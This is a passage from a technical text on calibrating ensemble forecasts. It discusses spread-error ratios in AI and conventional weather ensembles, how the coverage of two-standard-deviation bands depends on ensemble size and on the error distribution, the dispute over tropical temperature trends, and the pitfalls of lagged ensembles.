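Analysts can get around the problem by sorting the forecasts by spread, dividing them into groups of equal size, and computing the root of the average variance and the root-mean-square error within each group. They plot one against the other. For a good ensemble the points lie near the diagonal, so groups with twice the spread have about twice the error. With 500 independent cases in ten groups, each group's root-mean-square error has a sampling error of about 10%, so modest departures from the diagonal are weak evidence of poor calibration.

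When ensembles are small, grouping cases by spread puts some in the lowest group only because their few members happened to be close together, and the errors in these cases are larger than expected from the spread. The opposite happens in the highest group. The points then follow a line flatter than the diagonal, even if the members and the observation are exchangeable. An analyst can estimate how much flatter by treating one member of each ensemble as the observation and repeating the calculation with the others.

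### Ratios measured in AI weather ensembles

Recent AI weather models have ratios from about a third of the target to slightly above it. The end-to-end system of Almeida and colleagues, described earlier, has both good and poor ratios. They compared its forecasts from 337 dates in 2018 with a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a physical model. At the forecast origin, where the ensemble is seven estimates of the current atmosphere, the ratio averaged 0.60 over six variables. It ranged from 0.43 for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which is commonly mapped to show the flow about 5.5 kilometres up, to 0.68 for the north–south wind near the ground.

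The full ensemble, by contrast, stayed close to the target throughout the ten-day forecasts. The starting states had too little spread, but the second network added enough to make up for it. Almeida and colleagues did no rescaling after training. At weather stations the ratios were lower, from 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and from 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. They suggest the cause is that the network that converts the gridded forecast into station values adds no uncertainty. Errors in the station measurements would also lower the ratio.

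In the same test, the ratio was a poor guide to accuracy. ECMWF's conventional ensemble had a ratio of 1.24 on the first day, further from the target than the AI system's. The AI system's spread matched its errors more closely, but those errors were much larger, and its score for probabilistic accuracy was 71% worse that day.

Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting*, report a much lower ratio for rain. Their model takes five radar images of a storm and generates the next 20, covering 100 minutes. On 8,096 test sequences from the United States, the spread of 16 ensemble members was about 0.43 times the error of their mean. Both grew with lead time, and the ratio stayed nearly constant. Correcting for ensemble size, if they had not already done so, would raise the ratio to 0.46 at most. If errors were normally distributed,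 a two-standard-deviation band at a ratio of 0.43 would contain about 61% of observations, but rainfall is far from normal.

They suggest that larger ensembles might improve the spread. The derivation above gives little reason to expect this, because the expected variance with divisor $M-1$ doesn't depend on the number of members if they are drawn in the same way. More members would make the mean more accurate and the estimate of the spread steadier, but the ratio would stay close to 0.43.

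An experiment with HRRRCast, a model of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, isolates the effect of training. HRRRCast forecasts weather over the United States on a 3-kilometre grid. It is a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), its developers compare it with a separate model trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble, one version of this score is

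$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation, and the second subtracts half the average distance between members. If the members are nearly identical, little is subtracted, and if they are scattered too widely, the first term grows. The expected score is lowest when the members come from the true distribution of outcomes.

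With ten members each, the CRPS-trained ensemble had ratios close to 1 for most variables and lead times, while the diffusion ensemble was consistently underdispersed. Both ensembles were underdispersed for precipitation and radar reflectivity, an indicator of storm intensity. Carpenter and colleagues still see reasons to use the diffusion model because it preserves sharper and more coherent storms.

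They also compared HRRRCast with an operational ensemble that combines several physical models and includes some forecasts from earlier start times. For three-hour rainfall between late July and early October 2026, HRRRCast's error was 9% smaller on average, but its spread was far below its error at every lead time. The operational ensemble's spread was larger than its error at every lead time. That ensemble also forecast too much rain on average, but bias and measurement error can only lower the ratio of spread to error, so neither can explain its excess spread.

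### Proposed causes of underdispersion

The contrast in HRRRCast suggests that the training objective affects the spread. Training on the CRPS directly penalises an ensemble whose spread is wrong, because the CRPS compares members with each other as well as with the observation. A diffusion model learns to restore one noisy example at a time. If it learned this perfectly, its samples would have the right spread, but its objective has no term for the spread of a finished forecast.

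Other results support this explanation but don't settle it. Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*, added random noise to an existing weather model and trained it on a version of the CRPS with ten members at a time. They report ratios approaching 1 on forecasts for 2022. Almeida and colleagues also used the CRPS, but their starting states still had too little spread, so using the CRPS does not by itself guarantee a ratio near 1.

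Another explanation applies to two-stage models, in which one network predicts the mean and a second learns to generate the residuals, the differences between that mean and the truth. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026) argue in *Mind the Residual Gap* that the second network learns from residuals that are too small. The first network has already fit the training data, so its errors there are smaller than on new data.

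They measured a mean squared residual of 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 on new data in a system that turns coarse wind fields over the northeastern United States into detailed ones. If the predicted mean was right on average in training and a second network reproduced the training residuals exactly, the ratio of spread to error on new data would be $\sqrt{0.55/4.29}$, or 0.36. The measured ratio was 0.32 for a 12-member ensemble from CorrDiff, a standard two-stage model.

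Kim and colleagues then changed the residuals to resemble the first network's errors on a year of data left out of its training. This raised the mean squared residual in training to 2.19 and the ratio to 0.63. With a better first network, the ratio reached 0.72. The ratio roughly doubled, which is good evidence that small training residuals caused much of the problem, but a substantial gap remained. Another method in the same comparison reached 0.87, with a root-mean-square error 8% larger than that of their best version.

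Heavy rain seems difficult for all of these approaches. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the low ratios that remain for precipitation and reflectivity after CRPS training to the rarity of intense storms. Bias may also contribute. In the radar model of Nagashima and colleagues, the observed rain was often heavier than in all 16 members. For the two highest intensity thresholds, the area where a single member forecast rain above the threshold was only about 35% and 20% as large as the area observed. Part of the model's low ratio may therefore come from forecasting too little heavy rain, which widening the ensemble around the same mean would not correct.

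## How many observations a two-standard-deviation band should contain

The share of observations that should fall within two standard deviations of the ensemble mean depends on the number of members, even when the spread-error ratio is exactly 1 (the average spread matches the typical error of the mean). The usual figure of 95% holds for a very large ensemble with normally distributed errors, but with four members the figure is about 83%. A forecaster who expects 95% from four members would wrongly call a good ensemble over-confident.

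### The normal distribution and the worst cases

A normal distribution has 95.45% of its probability within two standard deviations of its mean. The half-width that gives 95% is 1.96 standard deviations, which most users round to 2. Rounding adds less than half a percentage point, or about one more observation inside the band for every 220 forecasts.

Other distributions can give lower coverage, but only down to a limit. Chebyshev's inequality applies to any quantity $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and a finite standard deviation $\sigma$:

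$$P(|Y-\mu| \geq k\sigma) \leq \frac{1}{k^2}$$

With $k=2$, the band contains at least 75% of outcomes. Cook (2016), in *Improving on Chebyshev’s inequality*, calls this result very general but very weak. Only unusual distributions come close to this minimum. Suppose a factory uses 100 units of electricity on 76% of days, 80 units on 12% and 120 units on the other 12%. The standard deviation is 9.8 units, so the band runs from 80.4 to 119.6 and contains only the 76% of days when the factory uses 100 units.

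Most forecast errors have a distribution with a single peak, and for these the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality gives a better guarantee. If $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{8/3}$, or about 1.63, then

$$P(|Y-\mu| \geq k\sigma) \leq \frac{4}{9k^2}$$

If forecast errors have a single-peaked distribution, at most one outcome in nine lies outside a two-standard-deviation band, so coverage is at least 88.9%. The worst case is a forecast that is exactly right on two days out of three and, on the third, has an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3 units. These errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the band misses a third of the days with errors, which is a ninth of all days. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, uses elementary calculus to prove the inequality behind this bound, and derives from it the rule in the title, that a band of three standard deviations contains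 at least 95% of any distribution with a single-peaked density.

Coverage can also be higher than 95%. If all errors within a fixed range are equally likely, the range extends only 1.73 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the two-standard-deviation band contains every outcome.

Both inequalities use the true mean and standard deviation, so they do not guarantee coverage when a forecaster's spread is wrong. The bands of the song-dating networks described earlier would have contained only about 31% of the observations, far below Chebyshev's minimum of 75%.

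### Heavy-tailed errors

Forecast errors often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very large errors are more common. Statisticians frequently describe such errors with Student's t-distribution, a family of bell-shaped curves. Its tails are heavy when a number called the degrees of freedom is small, and the curve approaches the normal distribution as that number grows.

Heavy tails hardly change the coverage of a two-standard-deviation band. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, calculated the coverage of bands of 1.96 standard deviations for t-distributions with the same variance. With more than about 3 degrees of freedom, coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95%. Heavy tails change the coverage of narrower or wider bands more, for example when the t-distribution has 4 degrees of freedom.

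| Half-width of the band | Normal errors | Student-t errors, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| 1.96 standard deviations | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The distributions in the two columns have the same variance. A few very large errors account for much of the t-distribution's variance, so more of its other errors must be small. This raises coverage near the centre and lowers it far out, and the two effects cancel at about two standard deviations. A forecaster who finds 95% coverage there has therefore learned little about extreme errors. In this example, errors larger than three standard deviations are about five times as common as under a normal distribution.

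Pernot tested the rule on 33 datasets of material properties. Each contained predictions from random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and the uncertainty of each prediction. He divided every error by its uncertainty and found that t-distributions fitted the results well in all but two datasets.

He set aside ten datasets because their tails or outliers were too extreme for a reliable test. Of the other 23, 18 had coverage compatible with 95%, allowing for sampling error and a tolerance of half a percentage point. The remaining five had slightly too much coverage, though never more than 97%. At one standard deviation, coverage was too high in all 33 datasets to meet the target of 67%, as expected with heavy tails.

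These results support a 95% target for two-standard-deviation bands when the uncertainties are the right size. They are not evidence that an ensemble's raw spread is the right size, because the datasets' creators had already rescaled the uncertainties to fit the errors.

The study also found that counting hits has an advantage over comparing variances. Pernot's variance test checks whether the squared ratio of error to uncertainty averages 1. One enormous error can dominate that average but adds only one miss to a count. Heavy tails made 16 of the 33 datasets unsuitable for the variance test and 10 unsuitable for the count. The two tests gave the same result on 13 of the 17 datasets suitable for both.

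### Ensembles with few members

So far we have assumed that the true mean and standard deviation are known. A forecaster with a small ensemble has only rough estimates of both, which lowers coverage even if the members are perfect.

Suppose the $M$ members and the observation are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance from the observation to the ensemble mean then has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, by the result in the previous section. Dividing that distance by its estimated standard deviation gives

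$$T = \frac{y-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+1/M}}$$

$T$ follows Student's t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom because the spread $s$ estimates $\sigma$ from only a few members and so varies from one ensemble to the next. The errors themselves are normal, and $T$ would also be normal if $s$ always equalled $\sigma$.

An observation is a hit if it lies within $2s$ of the ensemble mean, so

$$\text{coverage} = P\left(|T_{M-1}| \leq \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+1/M}}\right)$$

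For four members the limit is 1.79, and a t-variable with 3 degrees of freedom falls between −1.79 and 1.79 83% of the time. Neither the mean nor $\sigma$ appears in the formula, so the result still holds if both change from day to day. It also holds if the members and the observation are exchangeable normal variables that rise and fall together, because a shift common to all cancels out of $y-\bar{x}$ and $s$.

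The table gives this coverage for several ensemble sizes. It also shows how many spreads a 95% band must extend on either side of the mean, and the coverage of a band from the lowest member to the highest.

| Members | Coverage of the two-standard-deviation band | Spreads needed for 95% | Coverage of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 15.6 | 33% |
| 3 | 77% | 4.97 | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 3.56 | 60% |
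| 5 | 86% | 3.04 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.37 | 82% |
| 20 | 93% | 2.14 | 90% |
| 50 | 95% | 2.03 | 96% |

In small ensembles, most of the shortfall from the nominal 95% comes from error in estimating the standard deviation. With four members, a band that used the true standard deviation and an estimated mean would contain 93% of observations. Estimating the standard deviation as well lowers this to 83%. By chance, some ensembles have too small a spread and others too large, but these errors do not cancel. Most observations already fall inside the band, so widening it adds fewer than narrowing it removes.

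The spread-error ratio does not show this problem because it averages the variances over all cases before comparing them with the errors. A four-member ensemble can therefore have a perfect ratio and 83% coverage even when nothing is wrong with its members. A researcher comparing ensembles by counting hits would expect 77% coverage from a three-member ensemble and 95% from a 50-member one, even if the same model produced both.

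Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, warns of a related mistake in variance tests on ensembles with fewer than about 30 members. If a tester divides each error by the spread of its own small ensemble of $M$ members, the variance of these ratios should be about $(M-1)/(M-3)$, not 1. With four members this is 3, so a tester who expected 1 would conclude that the spread was far too small.

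If the four forecasts in the noon example were exchangeable with the observation, a 95% band would need to extend 3.56 spreads on either side of the mean, from 92.8 to 111.2 instead of from 96.8 to 107.2. With only two forecasts, the multiplier is so large that the band has little practical use.

The last column of the table needs no normal distribution. If the $M$ members and the observation are exchangeable and no two are equal, each of the $M+1$ values is equally likely to be the lowest, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The observation therefore lies below all the members with probability $1/(M+1)$ and above them all with the same probability. The coverage of the range is

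$$1-\frac{2}{M+1} = \frac{M-1}{M+1}$$

An ensemble needs 39 members before its range contains 95% of observations. With ten members, the range contains 82% and the two-standard-deviation band contains 91%. The band contains more because it extends beyond the highest and lowest members, but the 91% figure depends on the normal distribution being a good approximation for observations outside the ensemble's range.

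### Skewed and bounded quantities

A symmetrical band suits some quantities better than others. Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*, describe the normal distribution as a reasonable model for temperature and pressure. Wind speed cannot be negative and its distribution has a long upper tail, so forecasters have tried several skewed distributions for it. One of them, the generalized extreme value distribution, did especially well for strong winds in earlier comparisons, but it gives some probability to negative speeds. Baran and colleagues therefore cut it off at zero.

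Coverage alone may not reveal that a band has the wrong shape. Suppose hourly rainfall in wet hours follows an exponential distribution, which has its peak at zero and a long upper tail, with a mean of 4 mm. The standard deviation is also 4 mm, so the two-standard-deviation band runs from −4 to 12 mm. It contains 95.0% of the hours, as intended, but a quarter of the band covers impossible negative values, and every observation outside it is an hour of heavy rain. The chance of more than 12 mm is 5%, over twice the 2.3% that a normal distribution would put above the upper limit. A forecaster who assumed a normal distribution when using the band for flood warnings would therefore underestimate the danger.

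A quantile band avoids this. It has 2.5% of outcomes below its lower limit and 2.5% above its upper limit. For the rainfall example, it runs from 0.1 to 14.8 mm. The forecaster can read the limits from a fitted distribution, as Baran and colleagues' approach allows, or directly from the sorted ensemble members.

Reading 95% limits directly from the members requires a large ensemble. If the observation and the $M$ members are exchangeable, the interval between the $k$-th lowest and $k$-th highest members has coverage $(M+1-2k)/(M+1)$. The lowest and highest of 39 members therefore give exactly 95%, as do the second-lowest and second-highest of 79. These limits have the right coverage on average, but they vary between ensembles because they depend on one or two extreme members. A forecaster with only ten members has to assume a distribution to reach 95%.

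Quantities with two likely values cause another problem. If a storm will either hit a town or miss it, half the members may forecast 40 mm of rain and the other half none. The mean is 20 mm and the spread is a little over 20 mm, so the band runs from about −20 to 60 mm. It contains both outcomes, but its centre is an amount no member forecasts.

### Spreads that are too small and forecasts that are biased

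When the ensemble is large, the errors are normal, and the forecasts are right on average, a forecaster can calculate how much coverage is lost when the spread is too small. If the spread-error ratio is $r$, a band of two spreads extends $2r$ standard deviations of the actual error in each direction. Its coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between $-2r$ and $2r$.

A constant bias shifts the band without changing its width. If the spread correctly measures the random part of the error but every forecast is too low by $b$ standard deviations, the band's coverage is $\Phi(2-b)-\Phi(-2-b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

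| Fault | Coverage of the two-standard-deviation band |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.25, no bias | 98.8% |
| Ratio of 1.1, no bias | 97.2% |
| None | 95.4% |
| Ratio of 0.9, no bias | 92.8% |
| Ratio of 0.8, no bias | 89.0% |
| Ratio of 0.5, no bias | 68.3% |
| Bias of 0.5 standard deviations, correct spread | 92.7% |
| Bias of 1 standard deviation, correct spread | 84.0% |
| Bias of 2 standard deviations, correct spread | 50.0% |

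Small errors in the spread have little effect on coverage. A spread that is 10% too small lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, and a forecaster needs many independent cases to detect a difference of that size. Excess spread is even harder to notice, because coverage cannot rise above 100%. A band that is 25% too wide raises coverage by only about three points.

Coverage is also poor at separating bias from a lack of spread. A bias of one standard deviation lowers the spread-error ratio to 0.71, since the squared bias doubles the mean squared error. Coverage would be 84.0% for this biased ensemble and 84.3% for an unbiased one with the same ratio. The forecaster can tell them apart by checking whether 99% of the misses fall on one side, as they do with the biased ensemble, or about half fall on each.

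Ensemble size and lack of spread combine. If $r$ is the ratio after the correction for ensemble size, normal errors give

$$\text{coverage} = P\left(|T_{M-1}| \leq \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1+1/M}}\right)$$

Suppose a ten-member ensemble's band covers 84% of observations over a very long series. The table for large ensembles would give a ratio of about 0.7. The formula gives 0.8, because even a perfect ten-member ensemble would cover only 91%.

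### The dispute over tropical temperature trends

Expecting the wrong coverage can reverse a test's conclusion, as it did in the dispute described earlier between Douglass and colleagues and Santer and colleagues. Climate models forecast that the tropical lower atmosphere warms faster than the surface. Douglass and colleagues compared 22 models with satellite and balloon records, and counted the models and records as agreeing only if the observed trend fell within two standard errors of the models' mean trend.

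The formula for small ensembles shows how often that test would fail a perfect set of models. Suppose the real climate behaves like one more model, so that the 22 modelled trends and the observed trend are exchangeable and normal. Replacing $2s$ with $2s/\sqrt{M}$ changes the limit on $T$ to $2/\sqrt{M+1}$, and

$$P\left(|T_{21}| \leq \frac{2}{\sqrt{23}}\right) \approx 0.32$$

The band would contain the observed trend only 32% of the time, so a test that should reject good models one time in twenty would reject them about two times in three.

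Santer and colleagues showed the same thing by simulation. They generated series of artificial monthly temperatures from one statistical process, with persistence similar to that of the satellite record, so any difference in trend was due to chance. They treated one series as the observations and the others as models, then repeated the exercise many times. With 18 models, they found a significant difference at the 5% level in 65% of cases. With 99 models, they found one in 84%. The formula gives the same percentages. Adding models made the test worse because it shrinks the standard error.

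The natural variability that the standard error leaves out is considerable over two decades. Santer and colleagues describe five runs of a Japanese climate model that had the same physics and external influences, including greenhouse gases, and differed only in their starting states. Their temperature trends for 1979 to 1999 ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 °C per decade. Natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, fell at different times in each run, and the real climate is a single run of this kind.

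A standard error does have a place in the comparison if the aim is to test the models' average response to external influences. But the test then has to include the uncertainty of the observed trend as well. For the satellite dataset with more warming, produced by Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), the difference from the model mean was 0.049 °C per decade. The models' standard error was 0.021 and that of the observed trend was 0.132. Combining them gives

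$$\frac{0.215-0.166}{\sqrt{0.021^2+0.132^2}} \approx 0.37$$

This is well below the roughly 2 needed for significance. The original test gave 2.25. For the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) dataset, which shows less warming, the correction lowered the result from 7.16 to 1.11.

The corrected test is valid but weak, because with an uncertainty of 0.13 °C per decade, even an observed trend of zero would not have differed significantly from the model mean. Santer and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on the difference between surface and lower-atmosphere temperatures. El Niño warms both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared variability and reduces the standard error of the observed trend to about 0.04 °C per decade.

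The result then depended on which satellite dataset was used. The models' mean differed significantly from the UAH observations for all four surface datasets, but not from the RSS observations for any of them. Santer and colleagues considered the RSS data more plausible, partly because those data agreed better with other satellite and balloon records, but they did not claim to have settled which dataset was right. Their criticism of the 2007 test is sound with either dataset, since it depends only on the standard error.

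In a later paper, *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming*, Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues report that the models' mean warming in the tropical mid-troposphere is about twice the observed rate. In a large set of runs from one model, trends for 1979 to 2018 varied widely, and some matched the satellites. Of the runs from the latest generation of models, 13% had trends within the observed range. The observed trend is lower than in most runs but within the range the models can produce. This could be due to natural variability, models that warm too much, or both.

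*Internal variability and forcing influence model–satellite differences* estimates that natural variability has reduced the observed warming by 0.07 ± 0.07 °C per decade. It also finds that a flaw in the models' emissions data exaggerated warming in one of them by 0.04 °C per decade. The paper concludes that natural variability and uncertain external influences largely explain the gap between models and satellites. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, still describes the comparison as a failure of the models, using figures compiled by John Christy, who co-wrote the 2007 paper.

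The two-standard-deviation band cannot show which of these views is correct. It is the appropriate range for a single new outcome, but it widens as the models' trends differ more, so it can contain the observed trend even if the models' mean is twice that trend. Each period also has only one observed trend, so it provides only one hit or miss to count.

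## Bands built from overlapping forecasts of the same moment

Four forecasts of noon demand, issued at 8, 9, 10 and 11 o'clock, differ in age, so they are not four draws from one distribution. None of them includes what happens between 11 and noon. A two-standard-deviation band built from such forecasts can contain far fewer than the 83% of observations expected with four exchangeable members, even if each forecast was the best possible at the time. The shortfall depends on the series. For a perfect forecaster, coverage is 73% in one example below and zero in another.

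### News that arrives after the latest forecast

Overlapping forecasts are made one after another, and the observation comes last. Each forecast usually lies close to the one before it, and the observation is closer to the 11 o'clock forecast than to the 8 o'clock one. Dirkson and Buehner analyse ensembles whose members are exchangeable with each other but not with the truth. The members of a lagged ensemble generally aren't exchangeable even with each other, because the older ones tend to have larger errors.

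To see what this does to the band, consider an ideal forecaster, whose forecasts have the smallest expected squared error that the information at each origin allows. Write $v_h$ for the expected squared error at lead time $h$. When this forecaster revises a forecast, the revision is uncorrelated with the error that remains. Otherwise the forecaster could have used the revision to predict part of that error and remove it. On average, then, the squared error of the older forecast equals the squared revision plus the squared error of the newer forecast. For two forecasts $x_i$ and $x_j$ with lead times $i<j$,

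$$\mathrm{E}\left[(x_i-x_j)^2\right] = v_j - v_i$$

The expected variance of the ensemble is half the average of these differences over all pairs, so it depends only on how much $v_h$ grows between the youngest forecast and the oldest. Anything unpredictable that happens after the youngest forecast adds the same amount to every $v_h$, and the subtraction removes it. It does not cancel from the error of the mean. With $H$ forecasts, at lead times from 1 to $H$, that error is

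$$\mathrm{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h - \frac{H-1}{H}\,\mathrm{E}[s^2]$$

Late news therefore increases the error by its full variance and leaves the spread unchanged.

### An ideal forecaster of a random walk

A random walk changes at each step by an independent random amount that averages zero, so the best forecast at any lead time is the current value. If the steps have variance 1, the expected squared error of this forecast $h$ steps ahead is $v_h = h$.

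Two forecasts issued $k$ steps apart have an expected squared difference of $k$. The average gap between two of the $H$ forecasts is $(H+1)/3$ steps, and half of that is the expected variance:

$$\mathrm{E}[s^2] = \frac{H+1}{6}$$

The average lead time is $(H+1)/2$, so the squared error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = \frac{H+1}{2} - \frac{H-1}{H}\cdot\frac{H+1}{6} = \frac{(H+1)(2H+1)}{6H}$$

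Dividing the error by the variance gives $2 + 1/H$. Exchangeable members would give $1 + 1/H$.

| Forecasts | Squared error of the mean | Expected variance | Ratio | Ratio for exchangeable members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.83 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| Very many | $H/3$ | $H/6$ | 2 | 1 |

Adding older forecasts does not solve the problem. With two forecasts, most of the squared error comes from the step after the later one. With very many, that step contributes little, but the ratio of squared error to the variance of the forecasts is still twice what it should be. This is because the observation is the end of a random walk, which is typically further from the walk's average than the other points are.

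The coverage with two forecasts has an exact formula if the steps are normally distributed. Let $u$ be the step between the two forecasts and $w$ the step after the later one. The forecasts differ by $u$, so their spread is $|u|/\sqrt{2}$ and the band extends $\sqrt{2}\,|u|$ either side of the mean. The error of the mean is $w + u/2$. The observation is a hit if

$$\left|w + \frac{u}{2}\right| \leq \sqrt{2}\,|u|$$

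Dividing by $u$ shows that this happens when $w/u$ lies between −1.91 and 0.91. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance has a Cauchy distribution, which gives

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)+\arctan\left(\sqrt{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] \approx 0.58$$

A two-standard-deviation band built from two exchangeable normal members would contain the outcome 65% of the time. With four forecasts, the figure is 73% for the random walk and 83% for exchangeable members.

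The range from the lowest forecast to the highest also contains too few observations. With four exchangeable members it contains 60% of observations, but with four forecasts of a random walk it contains only 45%. The 45% figure holds for independent steps from any continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, whether or not it is normal.

Coverage falls further if even the most recent forecast was issued well in advance. If the forecaster builds the band from forecasts issued 5, 6, 7 and 8 steps ahead, the expected variance is still 0.83, because the gaps between the forecasts have not changed, but the squared error of the mean rises from 1.88 to 5.88. The typical error is now 2.7 times the spread, and coverage falls to about 47%. The band's typical width is the same whether the most recent forecast was issued five steps ahead or one, so the user cannot detect the lower coverage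 from the band alone.

Centring the band on the mean of the forecasts also reduces its coverage. An ideal forecaster's latest forecast already uses everything known at the earlier origins, so averaging it with older forecasts makes it less accurate. For the random walk, the latest of four forecasts has a squared error of 1, compared with 1.88 for the mean of all four. Centring the same band on the latest forecast would raise coverage from 73% to 81%.

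### Series that soon forget their past

The random walk is a favourable case because each new step changes the forecast by the full size of that step. In many other series, a new shock changes the forecast by less, because much of its effect has faded by the target moment.

In the extreme case, demand at each hour is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the best forecast at every lead time is the long-run average. An ideal forecaster issues the same number at 8, 9, 10 and 11 o'clock. The spread is zero, so the band has no width, and its coverage is zero if the distribution is continuous. The check therefore gives the worst possible result for an ideal forecaster.

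Many real series fall between these cases. A simple model for them is the first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new shock:

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + w_t$$

With shocks of variance 1, the expected squared errors at lead times of one to four steps are 1, 1.25, 1.31 and 1.33. Nearly all of the error comes from the shock after the last forecast. The spread reflects only the small differences between these figures, so the expected variance of the four forecasts is 0.087, while the expected squared error of their mean is 1.16. Taking square roots gives a typical error about 3.6 times the spread. With normal shocks, the two-standard-deviation band contains about 34% of observations.

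The four forecasts agree closely because data from 9, 10 and 11 o'clock contain little information about noon that was not already available at 8. An operator might mistake this agreement for a sign of confidence.

### How worse forecasts can raise coverage

Suppose a second forecaster also predicts the series of independent draws. This forecaster knows the distribution, which is normal with variance 1, but every hour issues a new random draw from it instead of its mean. The four forecasts and the observation are then five independent draws from one distribution. They are exchangeable, so the band contains 83% of observations, as it should for a sound four-member ensemble. But each forecast has an expected squared error of 2, whereas forecasting the mean would give 1.

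If the forecaster makes the random draws twice as large, each forecast's expected squared error rises to 5 and coverage rises to 93%. Someone who wanted coverage near 95% would choose these forecasts over both of the better alternatives.

The same thing happens less obviously when a model overreacts to new data or changes randomly each time its developers retrain it. If a model adds independent noise to every forecast, the expected variance of the forecasts rises by the noise variance, but the expected squared error of their mean rises by only $1/H$ of that. For four forecasts of the random walk, noise with a variance of 0.83 brings the spread-error ratio to 1 but also raises the squared error of the latest forecast by 83%. A developer who selects models by this kind of coverage will tend to favour unstable ones.

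Some variation between forecasts is deliberate, however. A physical weather model run once from each origin simulates one possible course of the weather rather than a best estimate, so its storms have realistic strength but may be in the wrong places. *The Weighted-Average Lagged Ensemble* (DelSole, Trenary and Tippett, 2017) analyses a simple statistical version of such forecasts. Each forecast of an autoregressive series includes random shocks of its own, as large as the real ones, so its expected squared error is twice that of the best estimate.

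Two simulated forecasts with lead times $i<j$ have an expected squared difference of $2v_j$, compared with $v_j - v_i$ for two best estimates. The table shows how much this changes the spread-error ratio for four forecasts, after the correction for ensemble size.

| Series | Ratio for best estimates | Ratio for one simulated outcome per origin |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| Autoregression with coefficient 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.06 |
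| Independent noise | 0 | 1.00 |

Both forecasters know exactly how the series behaves. They can still appear over-confident, under-confident or well calibrated under the check, depending on the series and the kind of forecast they issue.

### Lagged ensembles in weather forecasting

Hoffman and Kalnay (1983), in *Lagged average forecasting, an alternative to Monte Carlo forecasting*, introduced lagged ensembles as a way to average several forecasts without extra model runs, not as a check on calibration. They tested the idea on a simplified atmosphere, using a long run of one model as the truth and a cruder version of that model to make the forecasts.

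The averages were more accurate than single forecasts, mainly because averaging moves a forecast towards the long-run mean. A single model run includes simulated detail that nobody can predict, and averaging removes some of it. Averaging had no such benefit in the random-walk result, where it made the forecast worse, because an ideal forecaster's latest forecast has no such detail to remove. Hoffman and Kalnay improved the averages further by using regression to weight the members differently.

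Forecasting centres still combine forecasts of different ages to obtain larger ensembles. *Lagged ensemble vs burst sampling strategy for initializing sub-seasonal forecasts* (Vitart, 2020) describes centres that run only a few members a day, such as four, and pool several days of them into a lagged ensemble. ECMWF reports that pooling makes forecasts for the second to fourth weeks more skilful, even though the older members are less accurate. It also reports that a lagged ensemble is harder to calibrate because it mixes lead times.

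The mixture matters less at long lead times if the members are simulated outcomes. Once errors have almost stopped growing, a forecast that is three days older is hardly any worse, so the members become nearly exchangeable with each other and with the observation. Best estimates instead converge while the error is at its largest, like the forecasters with ageing information described earlier.

NASA's seasonal forecasting system shows one way to reduce the dependence on age. Its previous version, which ran until 2025, took members from four start dates five days apart and added six perturbed members on the last date. *Ensemble Generation for Seamless Prediction in the GEOS-S2S Forecast System* (Borovikov, Molod and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which takes the difference between two past estimates of the atmosphere and ocean, one to ten days apart, shrinks it, and adds it to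 the state on a single start date. Repeating this with other pairs of dates gives members of the same age.

A difference across ten days is usually larger than one across a single day, so they multiply it by

$$\alpha(\tau) = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\,(1-\rho(\tau))}}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of days between the two states, $\rho(\tau)$ is the correlation between values that far apart, and $\epsilon$ is the chosen size of the perturbation as a fraction of normal variability, such as 0.1. The difference between two such states has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho(\tau))}$ times normal variability, so the scaling gives every perturbation the same typical size. Members that share an origin can still have the wrong spread, but not because some of them are older.

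### Comparing AI weather models with lagged ensembles

A lagged ensemble also lets researchers study the spread of a model that produces only one forecast per origin. Brenowitz and colleagues used nine-member lagged ensembles for this purpose in 2024, when they compared the leading AI weather models of the previous year. Each ensemble combined the forecast from a nominal origin with four from earlier origins and four from later ones. This method works only on past data, because the later forecasts start from weather that has not happened yet at the nominal origin.

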